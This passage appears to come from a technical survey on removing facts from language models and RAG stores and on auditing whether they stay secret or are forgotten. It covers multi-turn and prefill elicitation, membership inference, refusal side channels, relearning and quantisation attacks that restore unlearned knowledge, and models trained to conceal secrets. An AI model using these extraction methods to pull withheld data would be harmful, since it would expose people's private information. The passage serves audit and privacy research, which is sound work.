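| Alias | Each fact only under other names | 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Base, plus records with the same subject and a different object | 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Base, plus differently worded records that lead to the same object | 33% | 13.6% |

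Facts leaked from the weights in 14 of the 12,228 cases, or 0.11%. Nearly all the correct answers after deletion therefore came through retrieval. Prompt style made little difference, with the residual between 6.1% and 9.9%.

Deletion worked much less well in the Noise database for countries than the averages would suggest. The model still gave the right answer about 35% of the time after deletion, compared with roughly 58% before. The averages also cover three of the twelve custom databases, including Noise for politicians, that produced almost no correct answers even when intact, so deletion could hardly lower their accuracy.

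Some of the recovered answers are probably coincidences, especially in Base, where no other record repeats the fact. If an operator deletes the record of France's continent, the record of Germany's continent still supplies "Europe". A store that had never held the record for France would give the same answer, so recovering an answer this way is compatible with forgetting.

### Why two of the measures agree

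The audit reports a third measure, the retrieval artefact rate. It counts correct answers after deletion when none of the records that the search returned states the deleted fact:

A(f) = 1[Y(f, DEL-ON) = o] · (1 − G(f)),

where G(f) is 1 if at least one returned record does state the fact, under any listed name. A and R were almost identical in every database. This looks like a discovery about the model, but Raeesi and Roed prove that it follows from the definitions:

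1. Suppose the weights don't leak, so L(f) = 0. The answer with retrieval off is then wrong, which makes the second condition in R true automatically. That leaves R(f) = 1[Y(f, DEL-ON) = o].
2. Suppose the deletion removed every record that states the fact. The search can't return such a record, so G(f) = 0 and A(f) = 1[Y(f, DEL-ON) = o].
3. R and A are now the same expression.

A and R can differ only if the weights leak or the deletion missed something. For direct questions on the sports Noise database, A exceeded R by two cases out of 160, the same as the number of leaks.

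The agreement therefore confirms only that the deletion was complete according to the researchers' own list of names. They used the same list to delete records and to look for survivors, so the check can't find a copy that the list doesn't cover. The list didn't include "Seat of Government" as another name for "Capital", so the audit counts the surviving record as a neighbour, though somebody who wanted the capital forgotten would consider it a second copy of the fact. The audit also doesn't cover records that only imply a fact, such as the minibus timetable and email.

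### How far to trust the figures

The 0.11% probably underestimates how much the weights store. An answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly, and with retrieval off the model often wrote several words too many. When the model continued sentences about countries in the Base database, its replies contained on average 18% of the words in the correct answers, but none of the replies counted as a leak. Some of those words may be common ones, and some may be the right answer inside a longer phrase. The LMLM's 38.5% on T-REx comes from a model of the same design and size, scored under a much more generous rule, and neither test distinguishes remembered answers from guesses.

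The main doubt about the residual through retrieval concerns a software setting. When no record reached the similarity threshold of 0.6, the audit's program searched again without the threshold and returned the nearest record, whereas Zhao and colleagues' design returns "unknown". This fallback always gives the model something to copy, so it probably raised the residual, but the audit doesn't measure by how much. An operator who cares about deletion should turn the fallback off.

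The custom databases held only about 100 to 240 facts each, and the test on the released database covered just 100 facts, with four correct answers and no leaks. Raeesi and Roed leave a test of all 54.6 million records to future work. A database that size could contain many more differently worded copies of a fact, so 0.7% may be optimistic. The experiments used only one small model, English text and facts that take one lookup.

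They suggest two repairs. The operator could delete every record within a certain similarity of the target, which would remove "Seat of Government" but might also remove "Largest City". Or the database could store each fact once and make other names point to that record, so that one deletion removes them all. The second is better where it is possible, because it doesn't delete unrelated facts.

Co-LMLM may make it harder to find every copy of a fact. It stores a separate entry for each marked phrase in each document, so a well-known fact can have many entries. Only the value, such as "Eastmere", is readable. The key is a vector, so the operator can't simply look up "Nora Vale, Birthplace". But each entry records its source document, which makes it easier to withdraw a whole document.

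### Removing larger pieces

Instead of masking individual facts, a developer can keep whole texts out of the weights. *SILO Language Models* (2023), an early example, describes a model whose weights trained only on permissively licensed text. Everything else went into a datastore, which the software consults while the model writes. In the retrieval method it used, called kNN-LM, the probability of the next word is a mixture:

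p = λ · p_store + (1 − λ) · p_model.

Here p_store reflects which words came next in similar stored passages, and λ sets how much weight it gets. A publisher can opt out by having its text deleted from the datastore. This gives a firmer guarantee than an LMLM does, because the model was never trained on the text in any form, although a permissively licensed page may state the same facts. Without the datastore, SILO did poorly on subjects its training text didn't cover. Adding the datastore greatly narrowed the gap with Pythia, a model not restricted to permissively licensed text, and sometimes put SILO ahead.

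*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) puts removable data back into the weights, but in separate modules called experts. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each data owner adds one expert to a copy of this model and trains it on the owner's data while the public part stays frozen. The full model combines the public expert with seven others and has 37 billion parameters. A router chooses four experts for each token. If an owner withdraws, its expert is removed without retraining. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

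Separate training reduces ability somewhat. A version with four experts averaged 47.8 on a range of tests, while a model trained jointly on all the data, with twice the computation, averaged 51.5. A joint model trained with equal computation on half the data scored 46.3.

An expert's training data can leak while the expert is in place. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted how many they could reproduce almost word for word within ten attempts. A model trained on the documents in the ordinary way reproduced 1.6% of them, and FlexOlmo with its maths expert reproduced 0.7%. The public model, which had seen none of the maths data, reproduced 0.1%, so some texts are predictable enough to reproduce without training on them.

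FlexOlmo works well when a publisher withdraws its whole archive. It is much less useful for removing the BIRTHPLACE, because removing one article means retraining the news expert, and each expert was trained on 50 billion tokens. Another expert may also have learned the town from a different source.

The clearest evidence that the training matters, and not only the editable store, comes from image classification. In *Models Designed to Forget*, Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) built a system called MUNKEY, which gives each training image its own entry in a memory. Each entry has a fixed key for finding it and a learned vector meant to hold whatever is particular to that image. To classify a new picture, the system retrieves the entries of the four most similar training images and combines the resulting predictions. During training, the software sometimes hides the picture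 and sometimes the memory entry, so the network can't depend on only one. To forget an image, the system deletes its entry.

For comparison, the researchers attached an editable memory to a classifier trained normally. They deleted 10% of a skin-disease dataset's images from both systems and ran a membership inference attack on each. The attack guesses from a system's behaviour whether an image was in its training data, and a score of 50 means it does no better than chance.

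| System after deletion | Attack score | Attack score if retrained without the images | Accuracy on deleted images | Accuracy if retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with editable memory | 61.5 | 49.3 | 100% | 75.5% |
| MUNKEY | 52.2 | 50.5 | 84.1% | 80.1% |

As with the BIRTHPLACE, clearing the ordinary classifier's memory did not remove what it had learned from its weights. MUNKEY comes much closer to its retrained version but doesn't quite match it, and Laguna and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of forgetting. Their result also concerns small image classifiers, which are very different from language models.

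### Could a general assistant work this way?

The first argument for such an assistant is that a small model can't store most facts and has to look them up. *KARLA* (2026), which describes another method of teaching models to use a database, cites an estimate that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 360-million-parameter model holds 720 million bits, or about a third of a bit for each of the 2.2 billion entries in Co-LMLM's largest database.

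Small models that look facts up can match or beat much larger models that rely on memory. The version of Co-LMLM trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, while an ordinary model trained on the same data scored 1.3%. According to Feldman and colleagues, Co-LMLM's score matches GPT-4o-mini's and exceeds Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The benchmark is designed to measure what models remember, so this comparison is between a small model that can look facts up and large models that can't. In *Search From the Start* (2026), a 400-million-parameter model trained to search the web beat the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, which worked without search, on average across question-answering tests. The smaller model's pretraining took about 6,700 times less computation.

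Savings like these give developers a reason to move facts out of the weights even if nobody asks for erasure. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) traces the idea to several earlier systems that used retrieval during pretraining. But a model that learns to search can still memorise the pages it reads in training unless the loss excludes the facts in them.

The main objection is that nobody has shown the approach working in a model close to the size of a modern assistant. The capacity argument also weakens as models grow. At two bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model has room for about 900 bits per entry in the same database, so it has far less need to look facts up.

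An assistant also needs facts to reason with. A doctor who had to look up every symptom wouldn't know which diseases to consider. Zhao and colleagues say that LMLMs don't currently handle questions requiring several steps of reasoning, or long passages of text. Even with simple facts, the models sometimes fail to do a lookup when they need one. Forcing Co-LMLM to do a lookup before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points.

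Training a language model to be an assistant uses example conversations full of facts, which someone would also have to mask. In Co-LMLM, this further training would also change the activations that serve as search vectors, so they might no longer match the keys in the index. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem. Dangerous abilities, such as knowing how to design a toxin, also aren't records that an operator can delete.

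The design looks most promising for an assistant that answers from one organisation's files. Most erasure requests there concern names, dates and addresses, which are easy to keep in a database, and the assistant needs little general knowledge. For a general assistant, a mixture seems more realistic, with widely useful facts in the weights and details about individual people in the store. The developer would have to decide which facts go where before training, so Vale's birthplace would be removable only if the developer had chosen to put novelists' birthplaces in the store.

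## Testing whether the fact stays secret

Few operators will have a model trained not to retrieve Nora Vale's birthplace from the store. Most will hide the town with an instruction, a filter or a check on the answers, and then tell Vale that users can't get it. Someone has to test that claim by trying to get the town from the system. One successful attempt disproves the claim, but a failed attempt supports it only for users who have the same access as the tester and ask similar questions.

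### What access the tester needs

The tester needs at least as much access as the people who aren't supposed to learn the fact. If an address is secret from everyone outside payroll, the tester should use an ordinary employee's account on the live system, with its real cache and permission rules. Testing the model alone would miss answers stored in the cache. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, cites a demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

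| Access | What it lets the tester do | Who else may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Question the whole system | Every user |
| Interface to the model | Question it without retrieval, many times over | Anyone with an account at the same provider |
| Token probabilities | See how close the model came to an answer it didn't give | Users of open models and some interfaces |
| Weights and activations | Look for the fact inside the model | Anyone running an open model |
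| Part of the store | Compare known contents with the system's replies | Employees; people whose files leaked |

The case in the last row is plausible. *DCMI* (2025), which presents an attack on RAG stores, considers both an attacker who sees only the replies and one who already holds about 1,000 of the store's records. If the claim has to meet the EDPB's test for an anonymous model, the audience includes the operator, so testing through the chat window is not enough.

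### Choosing the questions

| Type of question | Example for the BIRTHPLACE | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Where was Nora Vale born? | Protection that is missing or doesn't work |
| Reworded | Which town does Vale come from? | Protection that depends on particular words |
| Indirect | Which novelists belong on a literary tour of Eastmere? | Protection that depends on the question naming her |
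| Multi-turn | Is her home town on the coast? Does it have a harbour? | A fact given out in harmless-looking pieces |

The Microsoft study of unlearned models found that rewording a question is often enough to reveal the fact. In multi-turn tests, the tester has to judge the whole conversation rather than each reply separately, because ten truthful yes-or-no answers can single out one town among 1,024 even if no reply names it.

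When the target is a whole document or archive, the tester also has to make sure the questions cover it. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, checked this for MUSE, a benchmark in which models unlearn news articles or books. Their software, LUCID, extracts facts from the text as triples, each made up of two things and the connection between them. MUSE's 100 questions covered 0.8% of the extracted facts in the news articles and 7.1% of those in the books. These figures overstate the coverage, because a fact counted as covered if the questions mentioned both things, even if they didn't ask about the connection.

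LUCID then used a language model to write roughly four questions for each fact. The table shows how many answers about the news articles counted as leaks before and after unlearning by KL-regularised gradient ascent. An answer counted as a leak under the word-match rule if it contained every word of the reference answer, and under the entailment rule if another model judged that the two answers meant the same thing.

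| Questions and rule | Leaks before unlearning | Leaks after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE (100), word match | 33 | 18 | 45% |
| LUCID (69,609), word match | 4,688 | 3,702 | 21% |
| MUSE (100), entailment | 19 | 3 | 84% |
| LUCID (69,609), entailment | 23,605 | 21,650 | 8% |

LUCID found 142 times as many leaks by word match before unlearning. Jiang and colleagues emphasise this figure, but it is a weak argument because LUCID also used almost 700 times as many questions. The last column is more worrying because the small test made the unlearning method look much better than the large one did. The absolute numbers may be inaccurate. Some of the "leaks" may be guesses, since the comparison includes no model that had never seen the articles. In a manual check, only 76% of the facts extracted from news and 61% of those from books were accurate.

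Almost a third of the news facts also appeared in the retain set. LUCID drops these facts before writing its questions. Doing so removed 71–73% of the apparent leaks by word match, so a test that leaves them in makes unlearning look far less effective than it is. (The paper draws the opposite conclusion, although a higher score on these measures means more disclosure.)

A test of forgetting can reasonably leave out questions about facts that also appear in permitted documents, but leaving them out of a secrecy test can hide a failure. If users mustn't learn where Vale was born, an answer taken from a permitted document still tells them. The tester should keep such questions and word them to ask for the secret itself. "Where does the minibus stop first?" has the harmless answer "12 Mill Lane", but giving the same answer to "Where does the minibus collect her?" reveals the connection that the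 company wants to hide.

### Deciding what counts as a leak

The cheapest measure is text overlap. ROUGE-L recall, which Wang and colleagues used to test their retrieved instructions, is

ROUGE-L recall = (words in the longest common subsequence) / (words in the reference answer),

where the common words must be in the same order but needn't be adjacent. Suppose the reference is "Nora Vale was born in Eastmere". The reply "Nora Vale was born in Northby" scores 5/6, or 0.83, and reveals nothing true. The reply "Eastmere" scores 0.17 and gives the secret away. Using only the town's name as the reference fixes both errors, but still misses a description of the town.

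Comparing embeddings handles rewording better, but it also counts replies that only share the source's topic as disclosures. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a RAG system, asked about a medical paper, replied that the excerpts didn't contain enough detail about certain chemicals. The reply's cosine similarity to the paper was 0.72, above the 0.7 threshold for a match. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another gave only a 24% probability that the paper supported the reply.

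A judge model can recognise a description of Eastmere as a leak if it is given the true answer and a clear question, such as "Could a reader learn the town from this reply?" It also makes mistakes, and Xu and colleagues write that judges need calibration. The tester can calibrate the judge on replies that people have already labelled, including leaks, refusals and answers that name the wrong town. When leaks are rare, most of the replies that even a good judge flags can be false alarms. If 5 replies in 1,000 leak and the judge catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 15, of which 10 are harmless. A person should read every flagged reply and a sample of the others.

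The refusal rate is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of secrecy. A refusal can reveal the fact, as in "I can't confirm that Vale was born in Eastmere", and an answer that confidently names the wrong town doesn't reveal it. The tester should also ask about Vale's novels, in case the system refuses everything. Questions about an invented novelist are useful too, because any apparent leak there must come from the wording of the question or an error by the judge.

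### Membership inference on the model

Wang and colleagues tested for remaining traces of their targets with a membership inference method called Min-K, which works as follows:

1. Run the text through the model and record the log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it.
2. Sort the tokens by this value.
3. Keep the lowest K%. The usual choice is K = 20, so a 100-token text leaves 20 tokens.
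4. Average their log-probabilities. With M as the set of tokens kept, the score is (1/|M|) Σ_{t∈M} log p(x_t | x_<t).
5. Classify the text as training data if the score is above a threshold.

The idea is that a new text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, such as the name of an unfamiliar town, while a memorised text contains fewer. The threshold for classing a text as memorised is often set so that only 1% of texts from outside the training data pass it. The result is the share of training texts that pass, called the true positive rate at 1% false positives, which would be 1% for random guessing.

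Wang and colleagues report that their test found 4.1% of the targets before they hid them and 1.4% afterwards, and they treat the second figure as a sign that little memory remains. But the test already missed about 96% of the targets when nothing was hidden, so it had little power to detect a failure. Their method also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the drop can't mean that the model remembers less.

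Their comparison texts are another problem, because they were news articles from 2025, which differ from the targets in date and style as well as in whether the model trained on them. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) shows how badly such differences can mislead. On WikiMIA, a benchmark that compares older Wikipedia events with newer ones, a simple classifier that used only the words in each text, without querying a model, reached an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen outside text, so 0.5 is chance. When both groups came from the same collection, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.646, and adding information from a model's replies didn't improve it significantly.

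Min-K also needs token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) estimates them from the text of the replies and reports an average true positive rate of 42.0% at a 5% false positive rate on commercial models. An auditor who uses this method should also run a blind classifier on the same texts, because only the difference between their results is evidence about the model.

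A membership test doesn't show whether a model can name Vale's birthplace. The model may have trained on Vale's encyclopedia entry without being able to name the town, or have learned the town from another page. Maricato therefore recommends testing whether the model outputs particular facts. He took 500 documents from the training data of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, each containing an email address or telephone number. He gave the model the text just before the address or number and sampled 32 continuations. For 83 documents (16.6%), at least one continuation contained the exact address or number, and the model didn't produce it after unrelated text. An average over all 500 documents would not show these individual leaks.

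### Membership inference on the store

Tests of the store ask whether it contains a particular document. That matters when the existence of a file is itself sensitive, and the system needn't quote the file to give it away. In the test that Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Riddle Me This!*, the tester already has a copy of the document. A language model writes a one-sentence summary, to help the search find the document, and 30 yes-or-no questions about its details. A second model answers them with the document in front of it. The tester then puts the questions to the RAG system and computes

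S = (1/n) Σᵢ (1[rᵢ = gᵢ] − λ · 1[rᵢ = "I don't know"]),

where n is the number of questions, rᵢ the system's answer, gᵢ the correct one and λ the penalty for not knowing. A high score suggests that the document is in the store. The questions look ordinary, and a detector built on GPT-4o flagged only 1.2% of them. Testing one document cost less than two cents.

Nguyen and colleagues reduced the number of questions to five by making them open-ended, so that each reply could contain several details. They added a point for each reply that included a claim the document supports, and subtracted one for each "I don't know". Both teams used four language models and three collections of scientific and medical papers. For each collection, 1,000 documents were in the store and 1,000 were outside it.

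| Test | Questions per document | AUC | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | 30 | 0.927–0.995 | 26–91% |
| The same test, rerun by Nguyen and colleagues | 5 | 0.627–0.930 | 0–10% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5 | 0.757–0.991 | 31–91% |

The middle row is a harsh comparison because a system that guesses gets all five yes-or-no questions right about 3% of the time (1 in 32), so even a perfect score may not be rare enough to meet a 1% limit on false positives. The first and last rows aren't directly comparable because the two teams used different search models.

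False positives occur when the model can already answer the questions from its training or when the store contains a similar document. An operator can allow for this by running the same questions on a copy of the system built without the file. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* describes an attack that similarly calibrates its scores with a reference system.

These tests are less suited to a single fact. If the operator has removed only the address from the staff file, the test will still correctly detect the file. The colleague's memo might contain only the address, and Naseh et al. warn that two or three lines of text are too few to produce 30 useful questions.

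### When a refusal confirms the record

Both scoring rules count "I don't know" as a sign that the document is absent, but in a system with confidentiality rules, a refusal can be a sign that the document is present.

Suppose the system refuses 95% of questions about a colleague's disciplinary record if there is a file and 2% if there isn't, when it usually replies that it found nothing. If one colleague in ten has a file, then after a single refusal the probability that this one does is

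(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) ≈ 84%.

A user can learn almost everything from a refusal without seeing a word of the file. The refusal's wording can reveal more. Wang and colleagues give the example of a refusal "due to copyright issues", from which the user learns that the subject is on a list of blocked topics and why.

*Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (2026) points out that when a query lands in an empty part of an index, an attacker can infer that the record isn't there. To hide whether a record exists, the system must therefore behave the same way whether or not it does. A permission filter can achieve this if it excludes the record before the search, so that the model receives the same input as it would if the record didn't exist.

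A tester can ask the same questions about people who have a file and people who don't, then compare how often the system refuses, what it says and how long it takes. If the system refused 95% of the time for both groups, its refusal rate wouldn't reveal whether someone has a file. The system in the example would pass an audit that checks only for leaked text.

### How many questions are enough

Finding no leaks doesn't show that the leak rate is zero. If each question leaks with probability p, independently of the others, then n questions produce no leaks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest leak rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the p for which this equals 0.05:

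p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 questions, the limit p is 0.99%, so the system could still leak about once in every hundred questions. For n questions, p is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

Small tests can easily miss rare leaks. At a leak rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one leak in 200 independent tries is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

so more than a third of such tests would find nothing.

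Independence is hard to achieve. If the 300 questions are 30 questions in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a question always succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent questions and the upper limit on the leak rate rises to 9.5%. A judge that misses leaks also weakens the result. If it catches only 80% of them, the leak rate could still be about 1.2% after a clean result on 300 independent questions.

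An average leak rate of 0.5% can also describe very different systems. In one, a single wording out of 200 reveals the fact every time, and whoever finds it can share it. In another, every wording reveals the fact once in 200 tries on average, so anyone who repeats a question 600 times has a 95% chance of getting the answer. To tell these systems apart, testers should ask each question many times and report how many questions revealed the fact at least once, as Maricato did with his 32 samples.

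The limit applies only to questions chosen in the same way as those in the test. Attackers look for questions that expose the fact, so 3,000 answers to ordinary questions without a leak are weak evidence that the fact is safe from a determined attacker. Xu and colleagues ask testers to declare the pass mark and the number of attempts in advance. If the operator repairs a filter after a leak, the next test needs new questions, because the repair may work only on the old ones.

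### How well auditors find withheld knowledge

An audit that finds nothing is more convincing if the same methods have found secrets elsewhere. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while refusing to reveal it, then measured how often an auditor could work it out.

| What the model keeps secret | How the model uses it | The auditor's task |
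|---|---|---|
| A word | Gives hints about it | Name the word in one guess |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Follows it | Describe the instruction in five guesses |
| The user's gender | Adapts its advice | Choose between two options |

The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. When the questions were direct requests for the secret, the most effective methods had the tested model continue text that the auditor had begun, either the model's own reply or the user's next message. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, though guessing would get the gender right half the time.

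All the methods were largely ineffective at extracting the secret word through direct questions. But the protection was narrow because training had strongly suppressed only one English word, and also asking for it in another language notably improved the auditor's success. In ordinary conversation, the model's hints could give the word away even though the model never used it.

Methods that read the model's activations also helped in most settings, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without activating its knowledge of the secret, which leaves little for these methods to find. Finding no trace of Eastmere in the activations during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks this information.

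The type of access made a large difference here. Ordinary chat windows don't let users write the start of the model's reply, but anyone running an open model can. An operator whose users include such people should let the tester do the same.

The secrets were artificial, which can distort the results. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained two of the three kinds of model without any unrelated conversations. The secret then left unusually clear traces in the activations of the model with the secret word, which made the methods that read activations look better than they were. The audits also used only single exchanges. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might extract the secrets through a longer conversation, without any special method.

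## Testing whether the fact is gone

A system fails a test of secrecy if it reveals the fact even once. Its answers alone can't show whether it has forgotten the fact, because a system that never held the fact might guess it, and one that still holds it might not output it. A test of forgetting therefore has to compare the system with one that never held the fact.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that explains why. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

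I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Nora Vale had been born in Northby instead of Eastmere, the weights after unlearning would differ only by chance. Nobody can rerun the world with a different birthplace, so auditors build a reference system that never received the fact.

### What to compare with

For knowledge in the weights, the reference is a model retrained without the target, as in TOFU's forget-quality test. When retraining is impractical, as it is for the BIRTHPLACE, a model released before the fact became public can sometimes serve as the reference, but it will differ from the audited model in many other ways.

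To test the store, the operator can compare it with one built from scratch from the surviving documents, using the same chunk size, embedding model and summarising prompt. The files won't match byte for byte, because a language model may word a summary differently each time, so the operator should compare the records' content and the system's answers.

Testing a system that saves its conversations requires a replay, which means running the recorded history again without the exchange someone wants forgotten. BEMULA's control conversations similarly replace the deletion requests with small talk. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, shows what a replay can reveal that checking the deletion itself can't.

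Ramesh worked with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. As a model reads a conversation, it computes a pair of vectors for each token and uses them to write later replies. Ramesh recorded which exchange each pair came from and added a gate that sets how much each pair counts. To delete an exchange, the software excludes its pairs and recalculates the gate, without changing the model's weights.

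One reference, the local refit, recalculates the gate independently on the surviving pairs. The edited memory differed from it by at most 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹, well within the permitted 10⁻⁶. But this shows only that the software carried out the edit correctly. The model computed the later pairs after reading the deleted exchange, so they may still carry some of its influence. The other reference, the replay, recomputes those pairs.

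In one conversation, a user mentioned a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later updated it to $400,000. After the update was deleted, both the edited system and the replay answered $350,000, while a model that had only been told to forget the update still answered $400,000.

| Condition | Long chats where the deleted answer came out | Questions that leaked in 200 tries | Membership attack, AUC for each record |
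|---|---|---|---|
| Record kept, model told to forget | 54 of 96 | 18 of 18 | About 1.00 |
| Record's vectors deleted | 15 of 96 | 3 of 18 | 0.53–0.73 |
| Replay without the record | 13 of 96 | 3 of 18 | 0.50 would mean no difference |

The replay gave the "deleted" answer in 13 chats without being given the exchange. Some answers are easy to guess, and others are supported by the remaining text. Without the replay, all 15 disclosures in the row above would look like failures. The difference of 2.1 percentage points has a 95% interval from 0 to 5.2. Ramesh didn't decide beforehand how small a difference would count as equal, and so doesn't claim that the two systems behave alike.

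The last column shows that they don't. The attack used answer probabilities to tell edited memory from memory that had never stored the record, and it did better than chance on all 16 records tested. Pooling the scores across records had hidden this, giving an AUC of only 0.517. Pooling can hide even a perfect attack. If each record's score always rises slightly when the system has stored that record, but the 16 records have widely spaced starting levels, the pooled AUC is 17/32, or 0.53.

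Deletion can also go too far. In a pilot with 16 histories, Ramesh measured the probability of the deleted answer in the 10 that qualified. After editing, the answer's log probability was 1.75 natural-log units lower than in the replay, making it nearly six times less likely. Someone with a reference model could look for suspiciously improbable answers.

The experiments used small models, and the method worked less well on the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions than on the 4-billion one. A replay, which reruns the unmodified model on the remaining text, also rereads later messages unchanged, so if one of them repeats the deleted fact, the reference contains it too. In a timing test on short records, an edit took about 25 seconds and a replay took 0.7 seconds, so at that length the replay is a better way to delete than the method it was meant to check.

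### Retraining on related facts

Some tests change the model to see whether the fact comes back. Deeb and Roger's version works as follows:

1. Choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn them all.
2. Split them at random into a large set T (628 facts) and a small set V (157 facts).
3. Train the unlearned model on T.
4. Ask it about V.

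T contains no information about V, so if the model can answer questions about V again, the answers were probably still in the weights. The unlearning had taught the model not to give answers of this kind, and training on T undid the habit for V as well. The measure is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after step 3) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training).

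For facts Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods. For invented birthdays the researchers had added by fine-tuning, it was below 35% with two of the three.

The 35% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge remained, because the questions were multiple choice and a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same training. If the original model got nearly every birthday right, a 35% recovery rate is barely above that score, so the two methods may have removed almost everything this test can detect. Tests on fine-tuned facts, including TOFU's, can therefore make a method look better than it would on facts like the BIRTHPLACE.

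Deeb and Roger also tried the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught the birthdays to the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

Further training can restore unlearned knowledge even when the training text doesn't come from the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made models unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, then trained them on general public information about the same subjects, after checking that it didn't answer the test questions. A judge model rated the answers 1.27 out of 10 on average after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after the extra training, close to the level before unlearning.

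A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests how this happens. They had a model memorise lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" kept appearing, then unlearn them. Next they trained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" came back in every test after 17 training steps when the pair had appeared seven times in each list, but never came back when it had appeared once. Gradient ascent and similar methods had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them.

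Later work has partly explained and partly qualified these 2024 results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions in a model's internal representations, and that further training easily reverses these changes. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training text restores forgotten facts more effectively when it shares their sentence structure than when it shares their topic. An auditor who trains only on articles about novelists might therefore miss a birthplace that training on sentences of the form "X was born in Y" would recover.

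Some newer methods resist retraining better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned facts on five topics. After retraining on two of them, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000 steps. Giving the same training to a model that had never known the facts would show how many of those nine answers were guesses.

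Such a control matters because the training used in the test can itself improve the model's answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so it had no information about these people, but after the training it did significantly better on questions it hadn't been trained on. It had probably picked up patterns in how the questions and wrong options were written.

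Optimised prompts have the same problem. Łucki and co-authors used a computer-tuned prompt of 100 tokens to bring accuracy on a hazardous-biology test back to about 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens can carry roughly 1,500 bits, and that specifying that many correct answers takes about 1,430. The prompt could therefore have contained the answers, though this doesn't prove that it did. A related attack tunes the input vectors directly instead of choosing words. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single tuned vector can make a model produce 150 random characters, so the method can "recover" text that the model never learned.

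If an unlearned model and a model that never knew a fact receive identical training, and only the unlearned model recovers the fact quickly, then its weights still held information about it. That is enough to reject a claim of forgetting. It doesn't show that a chat user can get the fact, because recovering it this way requires permission to train the model.

Slow recovery is weaker evidence. The facts may be hidden in a way that this training doesn't undo, or the auditor may have chosen poor settings. RepNoise, a method designed to resist further training, failed to do so when Deeb and Roger searched more widely for settings. The model may also be too damaged to recover anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points after retraining, while some models that regained little had lost their general abilities.

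This test is awkward to use on a single fact because there are no other unlearned facts to put in T. For the BIRTHPLACE, an operator could copy the model, make the copy unlearn several dozen novelists' birthplaces by the same method, and retrain it on all of them except Vale's. The result would be evidence more about the method than about whether Eastmere itself is gone.

### Rounding the weights

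Quantising a model can also undo unlearning, without any training. Companies often quantise models to save memory, storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and the nearest permitted value to both is 0.3, rounding cancels the change.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that, with unlearning methods that try to protect the model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after it. Gradient ascent without that protection ruined the model, which is the only reason it seemed to resist the effect.

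Quantisation also changes answers unrelated to the target. Xu and colleagues therefore require the reference model to be transformed in the same way, so the auditor must also quantise the model that was never trained on the target. An operator who plans to run a model in 4-bit form should test it in that form, because quantisation can restore the fact without an attacker.

### Reading the activations

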